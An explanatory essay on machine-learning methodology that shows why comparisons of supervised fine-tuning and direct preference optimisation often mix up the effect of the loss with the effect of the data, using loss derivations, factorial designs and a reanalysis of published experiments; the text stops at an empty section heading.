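# Separating the effect of the training method from the training data when comparing supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation

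## The two training methods and the data each one reads

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two common ways to train a large language model after pretraining. SFT raises the probability that the model assigns to a given response to a prompt. DPO uses two responses to the same prompt, one better than the other, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Many open models go through both, usually SFT first. Researchers have also compared the two methods many times, with conflicting results, and in many of those comparisons the training runs differed in data as well as method. Separating the effect of the method from the effect of the data requires knowing fairly exactly what each method computes and what data it computes it from.

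A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Pretraining fits those probabilities to a very large body of text. The result, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the base model as a predictor and uses "post-training" for everything that turns it into an assistant. SFT and DPO are both post-training methods.

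### Supervised fine-tuning

An SFT dataset holds prompts, each with a response for the model to imitate, often called a demonstration. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The model is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it produces exactly $y$ after $x$. The second formula splits that probability by token, where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the response, $y_{<t}$ is the response tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the minus sign makes the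 loss zero or positive. The loss shrinks towards zero as the probability of the demonstration approaches 1.

Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, part of a widely used open-source training library, by default computes this loss only on the response tokens and uses the prompt as context. SFT trains the model towards every response in the file, including any mistakes it contains.

Training uses gradient descent. The computer takes a batch of examples, works out the gradient (the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a small step the other way. The learning rate sets the size of that step. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples, so repeating a run with several seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance. This check can fail unnoticed. Li (2026), in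 *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that a software fault had kept the seed from reaching the component that shuffles the data, so runs meant to be independent came out identical.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO needs preference pairs. Each has a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "win" and "lose"). The verdict may come from a person, from another model acting as judge, or from a rule of thumb such as trusting the larger of two models. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the loss:

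$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model against which DPO measures change, usually a copy of the model as it stood when DPO began. The log-ratio $\Delta(y)$ compares a response's current probability with its probability under the reference model, and is positive if the response has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive number $\beta$ scales the two log-ratios, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over all the pairs in the dataset.

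The formula looks arbitrary until one sees where it comes from. Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older and more laborious way of learning from preferences:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The reward $r(x,y)$ scores how good a response is. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another; here it is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from $\pi$, and it is zero when the two models agree. So the objective asks for high reward without straying far from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of straying. Its exact solution is

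$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But the equation can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the model: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical account of paired comparisons, then puts the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$. That expression contains only a difference of rewards for the same prompt, and so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, which a computer can minimise by ordinary gradient descent with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

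The gradient makes the behaviour of the loss plainer. Writing $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\Delta(y)$ for the implied reward,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

A training step moves against this gradient. In words: raise the chosen response, lower the rejected one, and weight each pair by how wrongly the model currently ranks it. (Readers who check the derivation in the paper's appendix will find the sign inside $\sigma$ reversed there; the version in its main text, given here, is the correct one.)

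"Ranks" here means ranks relative to the reference model. A pair counts as well ordered once the log-probability of the chosen response has risen relative to that of the rejected one since the start of training, even if the model still assigns the rejected one a higher probability. At the first step the model is identical to the reference, so both implied rewards are zero and every pair has weight 0.5. With $\beta=0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the weight falls to about 0.05 once the chosen response has gained 30 units of log-probability relative to the rejected one. With $\beta=0.5$, which they used for summarisation, 6 units are enough. A larger $\beta$ therefore makes each pair's weight fall after a smaller gain and keeps the model nearer to the reference.

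The gradient for SFT on the chosen response is $-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, with the same weight for every example. The first half of the DPO gradient is the same term with a weight that varies by example. Several research groups have noticed this, and *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) summarises their findings by describing DPO as a weighted SFT loss plus a negative learning signal. This overlap is one reason to ask what the weighting and the negative signal contribute.

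### One pair, two losses

The manual for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* gives a minimal preference pair, with the prompt "The sky is", the chosen completion "blue." and the rejected completion "green." Suppose someone trains a model on this pair with each method in turn.

| Part of the example | SFT on the chosen response | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: "The sky is" | Context | Context |
| Chosen: "blue." | Target; training raises its probability | Training raises its probability relative to "green." |
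| Rejected: "green." | Unused | Training lowers its probability relative to "blue." |
| Reference model's probabilities for both | Unused | Baseline from which the loss measures change |

The two losses can move in opposite directions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model initially gives "blue." a probability of 0.6 and "green." a probability of 0.1, and after some training these fall to 0.4 and 0.01. The SFT loss on "blue.", the chosen response, rises from 0.51 to 0.92. The DPO loss, with $\beta=0.1$, falls from 0.69 to 0.60, because the probability of "green." fell by a much larger proportion. The total probability of all other continuations rises from 0.3 to 0.59, although the pair contains no information about their quality. The example is consistent with Hugging Face's manual, which notes that in practice DPO typically widens the gap more by suppressing rejected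 responses than by promoting chosen ones.

### The usual pipeline

A pretrained model usually goes through SFT on demonstrations and then DPO on preference pairs. The SFT checkpoint (the copy of the weights saved after SFT) is both the starting point for DPO and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used this setup partly because the responses in a preference dataset typically come from an SFT model, so a similar reference model already assigns them reasonable probability. When they had no such model, they made one by first running SFT on the chosen responses. Hugging Face's software also uses the starting checkpoint as the reference model by default.

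The two stages normally use separate datasets. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) point out in *Balancing the Budget* that SFT typically requires expert demonstrations, which are slow and expensive to write, while preference data require comparative judgements, which may be easier to collect.

Developers of recent models often add a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training reinforces the correct ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this three-stage sequence for two fully documented model families, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Developers sometimes depart from the usual sequence. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the stages of Apertus 1.5 as SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. One branch of Olmo 3 goes straight from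 the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT.

Pipelines also differ in where the responses come from. A response is on-policy if it comes from the model in training, or from a very recent copy of it, and off-policy if people or other models wrote it. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model, hence the letter $\pi$.) The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes a Portuguese model whose developers used on-policy pairs for DPO. They sampled 32 responses per prompt from their own SFT model, scored them with a reward model, and kept the best and the worst as chosen and rejected. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes fully off-policy pairs for the DPO stage of its reasoning model, with chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B.

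Implementations called DPO can use different losses. The Olmo team divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response and sets $\beta$ to 5. After the division, this is equivalent to a $\beta$ of 0.1 in the original loss for a response of 50 tokens and 0.005 for one of 1,000, so it isn't directly comparable with the original default of 0.1.

Two benchmarks recur in the experiments below. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems whose final answers a program can check, and its test portion has 1,319 problems. AlpacaEval 2 gives 805 instructions to a model and to a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and the benchmark reports how often it prefers the model's answer to the baseline's. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a statistical correction for the judge's bias towards long answers.

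### What an ordinary comparison compares

The simplest way to compare SFT with DPO is to test the checkpoints at the end of each stage. *Olmo 3* reports these scores for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. From the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rises from 43.9 to 50.6, and the score on the 2025 AIME, a competition mathematics exam, rises from 57.6 to 62.7. The score on the MATH benchmark falls from 94.4 to 92.4. The team reports the scores to track progress through a pipeline, but they are close to useless as evidence about the two loss functions, because almost everything else changed between the checkpoints as well.

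| | SFT stage | DPO stage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Base model | SFT checkpoint |
| Source of responses | Mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 32B (chosen), Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) |
| Amount of data | About 2.27 million examples | 150,000 pairs |
| Epochs | 2 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Settings the team searched over | Learning rate | Learning rate and dataset size |

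The learning rates differ by a factor of 625. For the Instruct version of the same model, *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, used 8 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO, a factor of 80. The DPO checkpoint has also been through the SFT stage, so the comparison is between a model with some post-training and the same model with more.

Using the same starting point and settings for both methods removes several of these differences, but the data can still differ. Li built a common framework for 51 training algorithms and started both methods from the same Qwen 2.5 Instruct checkpoints, with the same optimiser, learning rate and number of epochs. On GSM8K, SFT beat DPO by 54.4% to 49.1% at 1.5 billion parameters, but DPO beat SFT by 83.9% to 76.4% at 7 billion. Li attributes the reversal to scale. However, the SFT runs used the dataset's reference solutions, whereas the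 DPO runs used pairs that the model had generated itself. The two arms therefore differed in both the loss and the responses, and the larger model may have had less to gain from the reference solutions and more to gain from its own. Ordinary "SFT versus DPO" comparisons also differ in both, and often in starting checkpoint, training budget and tuning as well.

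## What it means to isolate the effect of the method

A finding that DPO beats SFT, or the reverse, can answer any of three questions. The loss question is how the trained model changes if only the loss changes and the prompts and chosen responses stay the same. The rejected-response question is what the rejected response in each pair adds. The pipeline question is which combination of data, loss and settings gives the better model for a given cost. Papers often treat these as one question, but each needs its own comparison.

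| Question | Held fixed | Comparison that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Starting checkpoint, prompts, chosen responses | DPO on a set of pairs against SFT on the chosen responses of the same pairs |
| Rejected responses | Starting checkpoint, prompts, chosen responses, DPO loss | DPO with one set of rejected responses against DPO with another, such as a set no worse than the chosen ones |
| Pipeline | Total cost | The best SFT pipeline against the best DPO pipeline that the budget allows |

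A toy experiment shows why the answers don't carry over. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on responses with a fixed number of bold section headings, then counted the headings in its answers to new prompts. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading responses as chosen and two-heading responses as rejected raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. When the chosen and rejected responses both had three headings, DPO gave an average of 6.1, close to the starting figure.

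The answer to the loss question therefore depends on the rejected responses. Moving from SFT to DPO adds 76.7 headings if the rejected responses have two headings, and 1.7 if they have three. Neither figure answers the pipeline question, because someone who wants more headings could instead run SFT on responses with nine headings, which gave 24.6. Whether that is the better choice depends on what such responses cost and on how many headings are desirable, and 81 is plainly too many.

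Before-and-after tests of a DPO stage, like the *Olmo 3* scores, address only the pipeline question. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) nevertheless presents a statistically inconclusive improvement from such a stage as the marginal contribution of the curated preference data. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) is more careful and lists this problem among its limitations.

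*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) compares SFT on 951 good responses with KTO on 1,871 responses. KTO is a preference method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad, and it scored 57.3 on an instruction-following test, against 55.0 for SFT. But the SFT run updated all of the model's weights, whereas the KTO run trained only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), and the paper acknowledges that the comparison "isolates neither factor".

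### Every loss on every data source

The standard remedy is a factorial design, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher's work in the 1930s. The experimenter chooses the factors and runs every combination of their values, so two losses and two data sources require four runs.

Suppose that both data sources consist of preference pairs. The chosen responses come from a weak model in one source and a strong model in the other, and SFT trains only on the chosen responses. The scores in this example are invented.

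| | Weak data | Strong data | Gain from strong data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| DPO | 48 | 58 | +10 |
| Gain from DPO | +8 | +3 | |

Each data column contains a matched comparison. DPO is 8 points better on the weak data and 3 points better on the strong data.

Suppose two teams run only two cells each. One compares SFT on strong data with DPO on weak data and reports that SFT wins by 7. The other compares SFT on weak data with DPO on strong data and reports that DPO wins by 18. Both teams report their results accurately but name different winners, even though DPO is ahead in both matched comparisons.

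A little algebra shows where the 7 and the 18 come from. The main effect of a factor is its effect averaged over the values of the other factor. For the method this is $M=(8+3)/2=5.5$, and for the data it is $D=(15+10)/2=12.5$. The two crossed comparisons are then

$$\text{DPO}_{\text{weak}}-\text{SFT}_{\text{strong}}=M-D=-7,\qquad \text{DPO}_{\text{strong}}-\text{SFT}_{\text{weak}}=M+D=18.$$

The same formulas hold for any four scores. The teams will disagree about the winner whenever the data matter more than the method.

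The interaction is the amount by which one factor's effect changes with the other, here $3-8=-5$ points. (Some papers report half of this difference, so it helps to check which definition is used.) The interaction cancels out of both crossed formulas, so the two teams' margins, even together, cannot show whether DPO's advantage depends on the data.

Statisticians call this kind of ambiguity aliasing. It occurs when a design leaves out some combinations of changes, so that two effects can't be told apart. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, ran 16 of the 32 possible combinations of five changes to a small language model and listed which effects were aliased as a result. Sengupta also repeated every run with a second seed, but points out that repetition measures chance variation and does not remove aliasing. A comparison of SFT and DPO that changes the loss and the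 data together is an extreme case, because no number of seeds will separate their effects.

A missing condition also limits what an experiment can show. Li compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at two model sizes, but lacked the hardware for full fine-tuning at 7 billion parameters. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA matters more in the larger model.

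Some studies deliberately keep the loss fixed and vary the data. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) describes applying one DPO procedure to preference pairs from two sources, so that any difference comes mainly from the source. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares two data sources under SFT. Training on fresh samples from the model itself shortened its reasoning and preserved its accuracy, while training on a fixed dataset shortened the reasoning only modestly and substantially reduced accuracy. Such experiments can show that the data matter a good deal under one loss, but they can't rule out an effect of the loss because they never vary it.

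Reinforcement learning tends to make a model forget less of what it already knew than SFT does. It differs from SFT in two respects, since it trains on the model's own responses and makes wrong answers less likely. Lai and colleagues (2025) attributed the reduced forgetting to training on wrong answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested all four combinations of the two factors on science questions. The two on-policy methods, which train on the model's own responses, behaved alike even though only one used wrong answers. The two offline methods, SFT and a relative of DPO called SimPO, also behaved like each other. On this task, then, the source of the responses accounted for the difference in forgetting. This grid separates the two factors less cleanly than the invented one, because each cell uses a different algorithm and the two that learn from wrong answers do so in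 different ways.

### When the method has no single effect

In the invented example, DPO's average effect is 5.5 points, but its effect is 8 points on the weak data and 3 on the strong data. The average also depends on counting the two datasets equally. Averaging over three datasets like the strong one and one like the weak one would give 4.25. If DPO had scored 53 on the strong data instead of 58, its effect there would be −2 points. The average would still favour DPO by 3 points, even though DPO would be the worse choice for anyone with strong data. When the interaction is that large, the effects should be reported separately, each with its conditions.

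In a pretraining example from Sengupta, adding a gate to the model's attention layers, with a cut elsewhere to keep the model's size similar, reduced the loss by 0.019 when it was the only change. Its average effect across combinations with the other changes was close to zero.

An interaction that changes only the size of an effect may partly reflect the scoring scale, since gaining 3 points near the top of a benchmark can be harder than gaining 8 in the middle. The scale can't explain a change of sign, because any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order also keeps the sign of each effect.

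Interactions are also harder to detect than main effects. If each of the four cells has one independent run, and scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error is $\sigma$ for a main effect, $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ for a matched comparison and $2\sigma$ for the interaction. Li measured a $\sigma$ of about 2 points for DPO at 3 billion parameters, from only two seeds. If every cell varied that much, the interaction would have a standard error of about 4 points, and an interaction of −5 would be only slightly more than one standard error from zero.

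There is good reason to expect the difference between the effects of SFT and DPO to depend on the data. SFT pulls the model towards the chosen responses, which should help if they are better than the model's own and hurt if they are worse. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, which can be informative even when both are poor.

The results of Geng and colleagues fit this account. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using pairs of responses written by models weaker than Llama 3. Before this training, the model averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks. SFT on the chosen responses reduced the average to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5, a matched effect of 8.4 points.

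They then trained another model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The gain from SFT grew steadily with the quality of the responses. The gain from DPO levelled off once the chosen responses were about as good as those of the model being trained. DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model improved the model more than SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter one.

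I would not lean on the exact size of that last gap.

For each source of chosen responses, Geng and colleagues kept the best of up to six DPO runs, each with different rejected responses. They also note that the starting model had already undergone SFT on even stronger material, so further SFT may have had less to add.

On other tasks, SFT does better than DPO on matched data. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) compares training methods for models that fill gaps in computer code. On the same pairs, SFT on the chosen responses tied with ORPO, a preference method that includes an SFT term, while DPO's performance collapsed. The paper's explanation is that DPO can reward completions that run past the end of the gap.

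Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, suggest how to predict which case applies. If the reference model already gives the best responses a high probability, supervised training on good responses can be enough. If it gives them a low probability, it helps to lower the probability of bad responses, as DPO does, or to sample new responses during training. On this view, the method's effect depends on how the data relate to the reference model, so a single ranking of SFT and DPO has little meaning.

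### Unequal data formats

An obvious objection is that DPO needs pairs of responses and SFT needs single ones, so their data can never be equal and no experiment can cleanly isolate the effect of the loss. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) designed their study, *Fixing It in Post*, around this difficulty. They wanted to compare training datasets, so they fixed the method at SFT, on the grounds that a preference algorithm "directly determines the type and structure of data it can effectively utilize". They then ran DPO on top of each SFT model, and their own data mixture stayed ahead. Their choice makes sense for a study of datasets, but it leaves the comparison between SFT and DPO open.

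The objection conflates the data given to an arm with the data its loss can use. Researchers can give both arms the same file of preference pairs. The SFT loss does not use the rejected responses, so replacing them all would not change the SFT run. This is a property of the SFT loss, so it is part of the effect under study and not a confound. SFT still benefits from the preference judgement, which determined which response to imitate.

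Running SFT on the rejected responses too, so that both methods use all the text, would not make the comparison fairer, because SFT can only train the model to imitate those responses. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) includes a test of SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses of UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. On AlpacaEval, this scored slightly lower than SFT on the chosen responses alone. Both SFT versions scored below 3%, whereas DPO scored between about 5% and 17%, depending on the model and the metric.

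The reply works less well for a dataset of demonstrations, which has no rejected responses. The cost of producing them counts against DPO in any comparison of pipelines. A dataset of preference pairs may also be a poor source of demonstrations. *Small-Margin Preferences* suggests this is true of UltraFeedback, which was designed for preference learning. A matched comparison on UltraFeedback is valid for that dataset, but a dataset written for SFT would need another column in the grid.

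### The case for comparing whole pipelines

Practitioners choose between DPO and SFT pipelines that each have their own data, so the effect of the loss alone may matter little to them. On this view, an equal-data experiment can even hide a method's main advantage, if that advantage is the ability to use cheaper data.

A comparison restricted to strong data would miss the gains DPO can make from weak data. The developers of Tülu 3 built its preference data with strong models and a GPT-4o judge, and the judging alone cost roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced all of that data with pairs of responses from two small models, treating the larger model's response as the chosen one. After DPO, the average score was 63.4 with the new data and 63.0 with the original. Their other experiments suggest that SFT on such weak responses would have gained little or done harm.

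Whole-pipeline comparisons are right for a purchasing decision if the buyer's costs resemble the study's. Raghavendra and colleagues, for instance, fix a budget for data annotation and look for the best split between SFT and preference training. They assume that prompts are already available and that engineering costs are the same for both. The best split may be different for a team that has to pay for prompts or already owns a large set of preference pairs.

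Comparing two pipelines can also miss a better third one. In the invented example, a practitioner who tests SFT on strong data (55) against DPO on weak data (48) will choose SFT and never learn that DPO on the strong data would have scored 58. But that 3-point gain on matched data does not by itself justify the cost of DPO. If the money for the rejected responses could instead buy enough extra demonstrations to bring SFT to 60, SFT is the better purchase, even though DPO scores higher when both methods use the same pairs.

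## Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses only

The loss question can be tested without collecting new data, because a preference dataset already contains what both arms need. Both arms start from the same checkpoint. The DPO arm trains on the full preference pairs, while the SFT arm, called chosen-only SFT, trains on a copy of the same file with every rejected response removed. Both models are then tested in the same way.

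The control holds the prompts and the chosen responses constant, including the quality and authorship of those responses, but the two arms still differ in other ways. DPO also trains on the rejected responses, so it processes roughly twice as much response text in one pass over the dataset. Each loss has its own best learning rate, and DPO also requires setting $\beta$, so one arm can be better tuned than the other. Only the DPO arm gets the information in the rejected responses, and that difference is part of the effect under study.

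Deleting the rejected responses can leave duplicates. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions per prompt, ranked them and made all six possible pairs. The best completion is the chosen response in three of those pairs, the second-best in two and the third-best in one, so half of the SFT examples are copies of the best completion. Removing the duplicates would give all three completions equal weight and lower the average quality of the SFT data. Keeping them matches DPO more closely, because each completion then appears in the SFT data as often as it appears as the chosen response in DPO.

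### How far imitation can go

Even with one pair and unlimited training, the two losses have different solutions. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an example with three possible responses, of which the dataset compares only two. The SFT loss reaches zero only if the chosen response has probability 1. The DPO loss reaches zero once the rejected response has probability 0, even if the chosen response has probability 0.2 and the unrated response has 0.8. The split between these two depends on the model's starting point and the path of training. The starting checkpoint can therefore affect the result of DPO even in this idealised case, where it has no effect on the result of SFT.

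SFT has a limit of its own when the chosen responses come from the starting model. Suppose that this model, $\pi_0$, writes two independent responses to each prompt and a judge with a consistent ranking picks the better one. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the model's responses that rank below $y$. Ignoring ties, the chosen responses have the distribution

$$\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y\mid x)=2F(y)\,\pi_0(y\mid x),$$

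and so would a model that imitated them perfectly. That model would beat $\pi_0$ two times in three: among three independent responses each is equally likely to be the best, and the imitator in effect has two of them. Its KL divergence from $\pi_0$ would be $\ln 2-\tfrac12$, or about 0.19, which is very little for a whole response.

DPO has no such ceiling, because it can keep widening the gap between the two responses, and $\beta$ influences how far it goes. Chosen-only SFT on pairs like these should therefore give only a small gain, so a small gain doesn't necessarily mean the baseline was run badly. The ceiling applies to ordinary sampling, and a model that always picks the most likely next token can do better or worse. Stricter selection raises the ceiling. For example, SFT on the best of four samples could beat the starting model four times in five, but this would require a different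 dataset.

### The baseline in the original DPO paper

Chosen-only SFT dates from the 2023 paper that introduced DPO, in which Rafailov and colleagues called it Preferred-FT and ran it on three tasks. Their models were very small by present standards, and the experimental design differed between tasks.

| Task | Preferred-FT starts from | DPO starts from | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | GPT-J after SFT on human-written summaries | The same checkpoint | Win rate against human-written summaries |
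| Dialogue | Pythia-2.8B, a base model | The Preferred-FT checkpoint | Win rate against the dataset's chosen responses |
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2-large after SFT on film reviews | The same checkpoint | Score from a sentiment classifier, at a given KL divergence from the start |

Summarisation is the cleanest of these comparisons. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries were preferred to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, while Preferred-FT did not perform significantly better than the checkpoint from which both methods started. Human ratings give some indirect support, since raters preferred DPO's summaries to those of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, 58% of the time, and preferred the starting checkpoint's summaries to the same PPO summaries 43% of the time.

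The summaries in the preference pairs came from a model much like the starting checkpoint, so the ceiling on imitation applies at least roughly. The experiment is good evidence that DPO gains more than SFT from pairs whose summaries are about as good as the model's own. It can't show that DPO would win if the chosen summaries were much better than that. Too low a learning rate also produces a run that barely moves, and only a sweep of learning rates for Preferred-FT would rule that out. However, Rafailov and colleagues had hardly tuned DPO's $\beta$ either.

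In the dialogue experiment, no suitable SFT model existed, so DPO started from the Preferred-FT model and had two stages of training to Preferred-FT's one. DPO produced better responses than the chosen ones in the test set. It also did about as well as a procedure that needs much more compute, which samples 128 responses from the Preferred-FT model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. This shows that the second stage helped, but not whether another method would have worked as well as DPO in that stage.

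The evaluation in the dialogue task also favours DPO. It measures how often a model's output beats the chosen responses. Preferred-FT is trained to imitate those responses, and a model that imitated them perfectly would win half the time.

For the film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues used the starting checkpoint to generate completions for 25,000 openings, then ranked them with the same classifier that later scored the models. Both methods therefore started from the same model, and there was no noise from a judge. DPO achieved the highest reward for any given distance from the starting model. But the sweep of 22 runs included four values of $\beta$ for DPO, from 0.05 to 5, whereas the Preferred-FT runs differed only in their random seed. Some of DPO's advantage in this comparison may therefore come from tuning.

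Each chosen completion here is the better of two samples from the starting model, so the ceiling applies exactly, apart from ties. SFT that imitated these completions perfectly would end about 0.19 units of KL from the starting model, while the PPO runs in the same sweep had targets of 3 to 12. More epochs or a higher learning rate could move SFT further, but only by overfitting the training examples. The experiment supports a claim about DPO's ability to gain reward by moving further from the starting model, but it provides little evidence about the best SFT could do with the same samples and a stricter filter.

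### The starting checkpoint

Every before-and-after test of a DPO stage has the same flaw as the dialogue comparison. Four training runs separate the possible explanations: SFT, SFT for twice as long, SFT followed by DPO, and DPO from the base model.

| Comparison | What differs | What a gap can mean |
|---|---|---|
| SFT then DPO, against SFT once | A whole extra stage | DPO helps, or any further training helps |
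| SFT twice as long, against SFT once | More SFT | The first SFT stage stopped too early |
| SFT then DPO, against SFT twice as long | The loss in the second stage | DPO does more than SFT from this checkpoint |
| DPO from the base model, against SFT once | The loss in the only stage | DPO does more than SFT on a model with no post-training |
| SFT then DPO, against DPO from the base model | An SFT stage before DPO | DPO benefits from SFT first |

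The usual before-and-after comparison is the sum of two effects:

$$\underbrace{S_{\text{SFT, DPO}}-S_{\text{SFT}}}_{\text{before and after}}=\underbrace{\big(S_{\text{SFT, DPO}}-S_{\text{SFT, SFT}}\big)}_{\text{effect of the loss}}+\underbrace{\big(S_{\text{SFT, SFT}}-S_{\text{SFT}}\big)}_{\text{effect of more training}},$$

where $S$ is the test score after the stages in the subscript. Continued SFT supplies the missing score, $S_{\text{SFT, SFT}}$. It starts from the checkpoint at which DPO starts, so both arms share their history. It should train on the chosen responses of the DPO pairs. If the extra SFT goes over the old demonstrations again, the arms have the same history but different data.

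Starting both DPO and a single SFT stage from the base model also gives the two arms the same history. However, a base model may give the chosen responses very low probability, a condition that DPO's inventors tried to avoid.

More training can have a large effect. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) trained Gemma-1.1-it-7B, a small open model, with SFT and then with several rounds of M-DPO, a version of DPO for models that solve problems over several turns. M-DPO raised the score on the MATH benchmark by 5.6 points to 46.7 after one epoch of SFT, and by 5.8 points to 49.8 after two. The SFT checkpoints therefore scored 41.1 and 44.0, so the second epoch of SFT added 2.9 points by itself. The M-DPO model trained after one epoch of SFT is 5.6 points ahead of the one-epoch checkpoint but only 2.7 ahead of the two-epoch checkpoint, so the choice of baseline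 accounts for about half of the apparent effect of the preference stage.

On GSM8K, a second epoch of SFT accounts for almost none of M-DPO's lead, which is 5.5 points over one epoch and 5.3 over two. This comparison only approximates the proper control, since the second epoch repeated the SFT data and M-DPO used preference data, but it shows that we can't predict the size of the correction. The strongest model in the study had three epochs of SFT before M-DPO.

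A different starting checkpoint can reverse the direction of DPO's effect. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) tested two models on two datasets of human-written answers, which gave four settings. In each, it ran the same DPO from the unchanged instruction-tuned model and from that model after SFT on the human answers. It then compared the model's answers with human answers to the same prompts using energy distance, a statistical distance between two samples. DPO from the unchanged model moved the answers closer to human ones in three of the four settings, but DPO after SFT moved them further away in all four.

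This is partly expected, because a model fresh from SFT on human answers is already close to them, so most further changes will move it away, whatever the loss. Continued SFT would show how much of the movement is specific to DPO. Still, the result is enough to refute any claim of the form "DPO makes answers more human" that omits the starting checkpoint. DPO also lowered the likelihood of held-out human answers from both starting points, so likelihoods alone would have shown no difference between them.

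### Two studies from 2024

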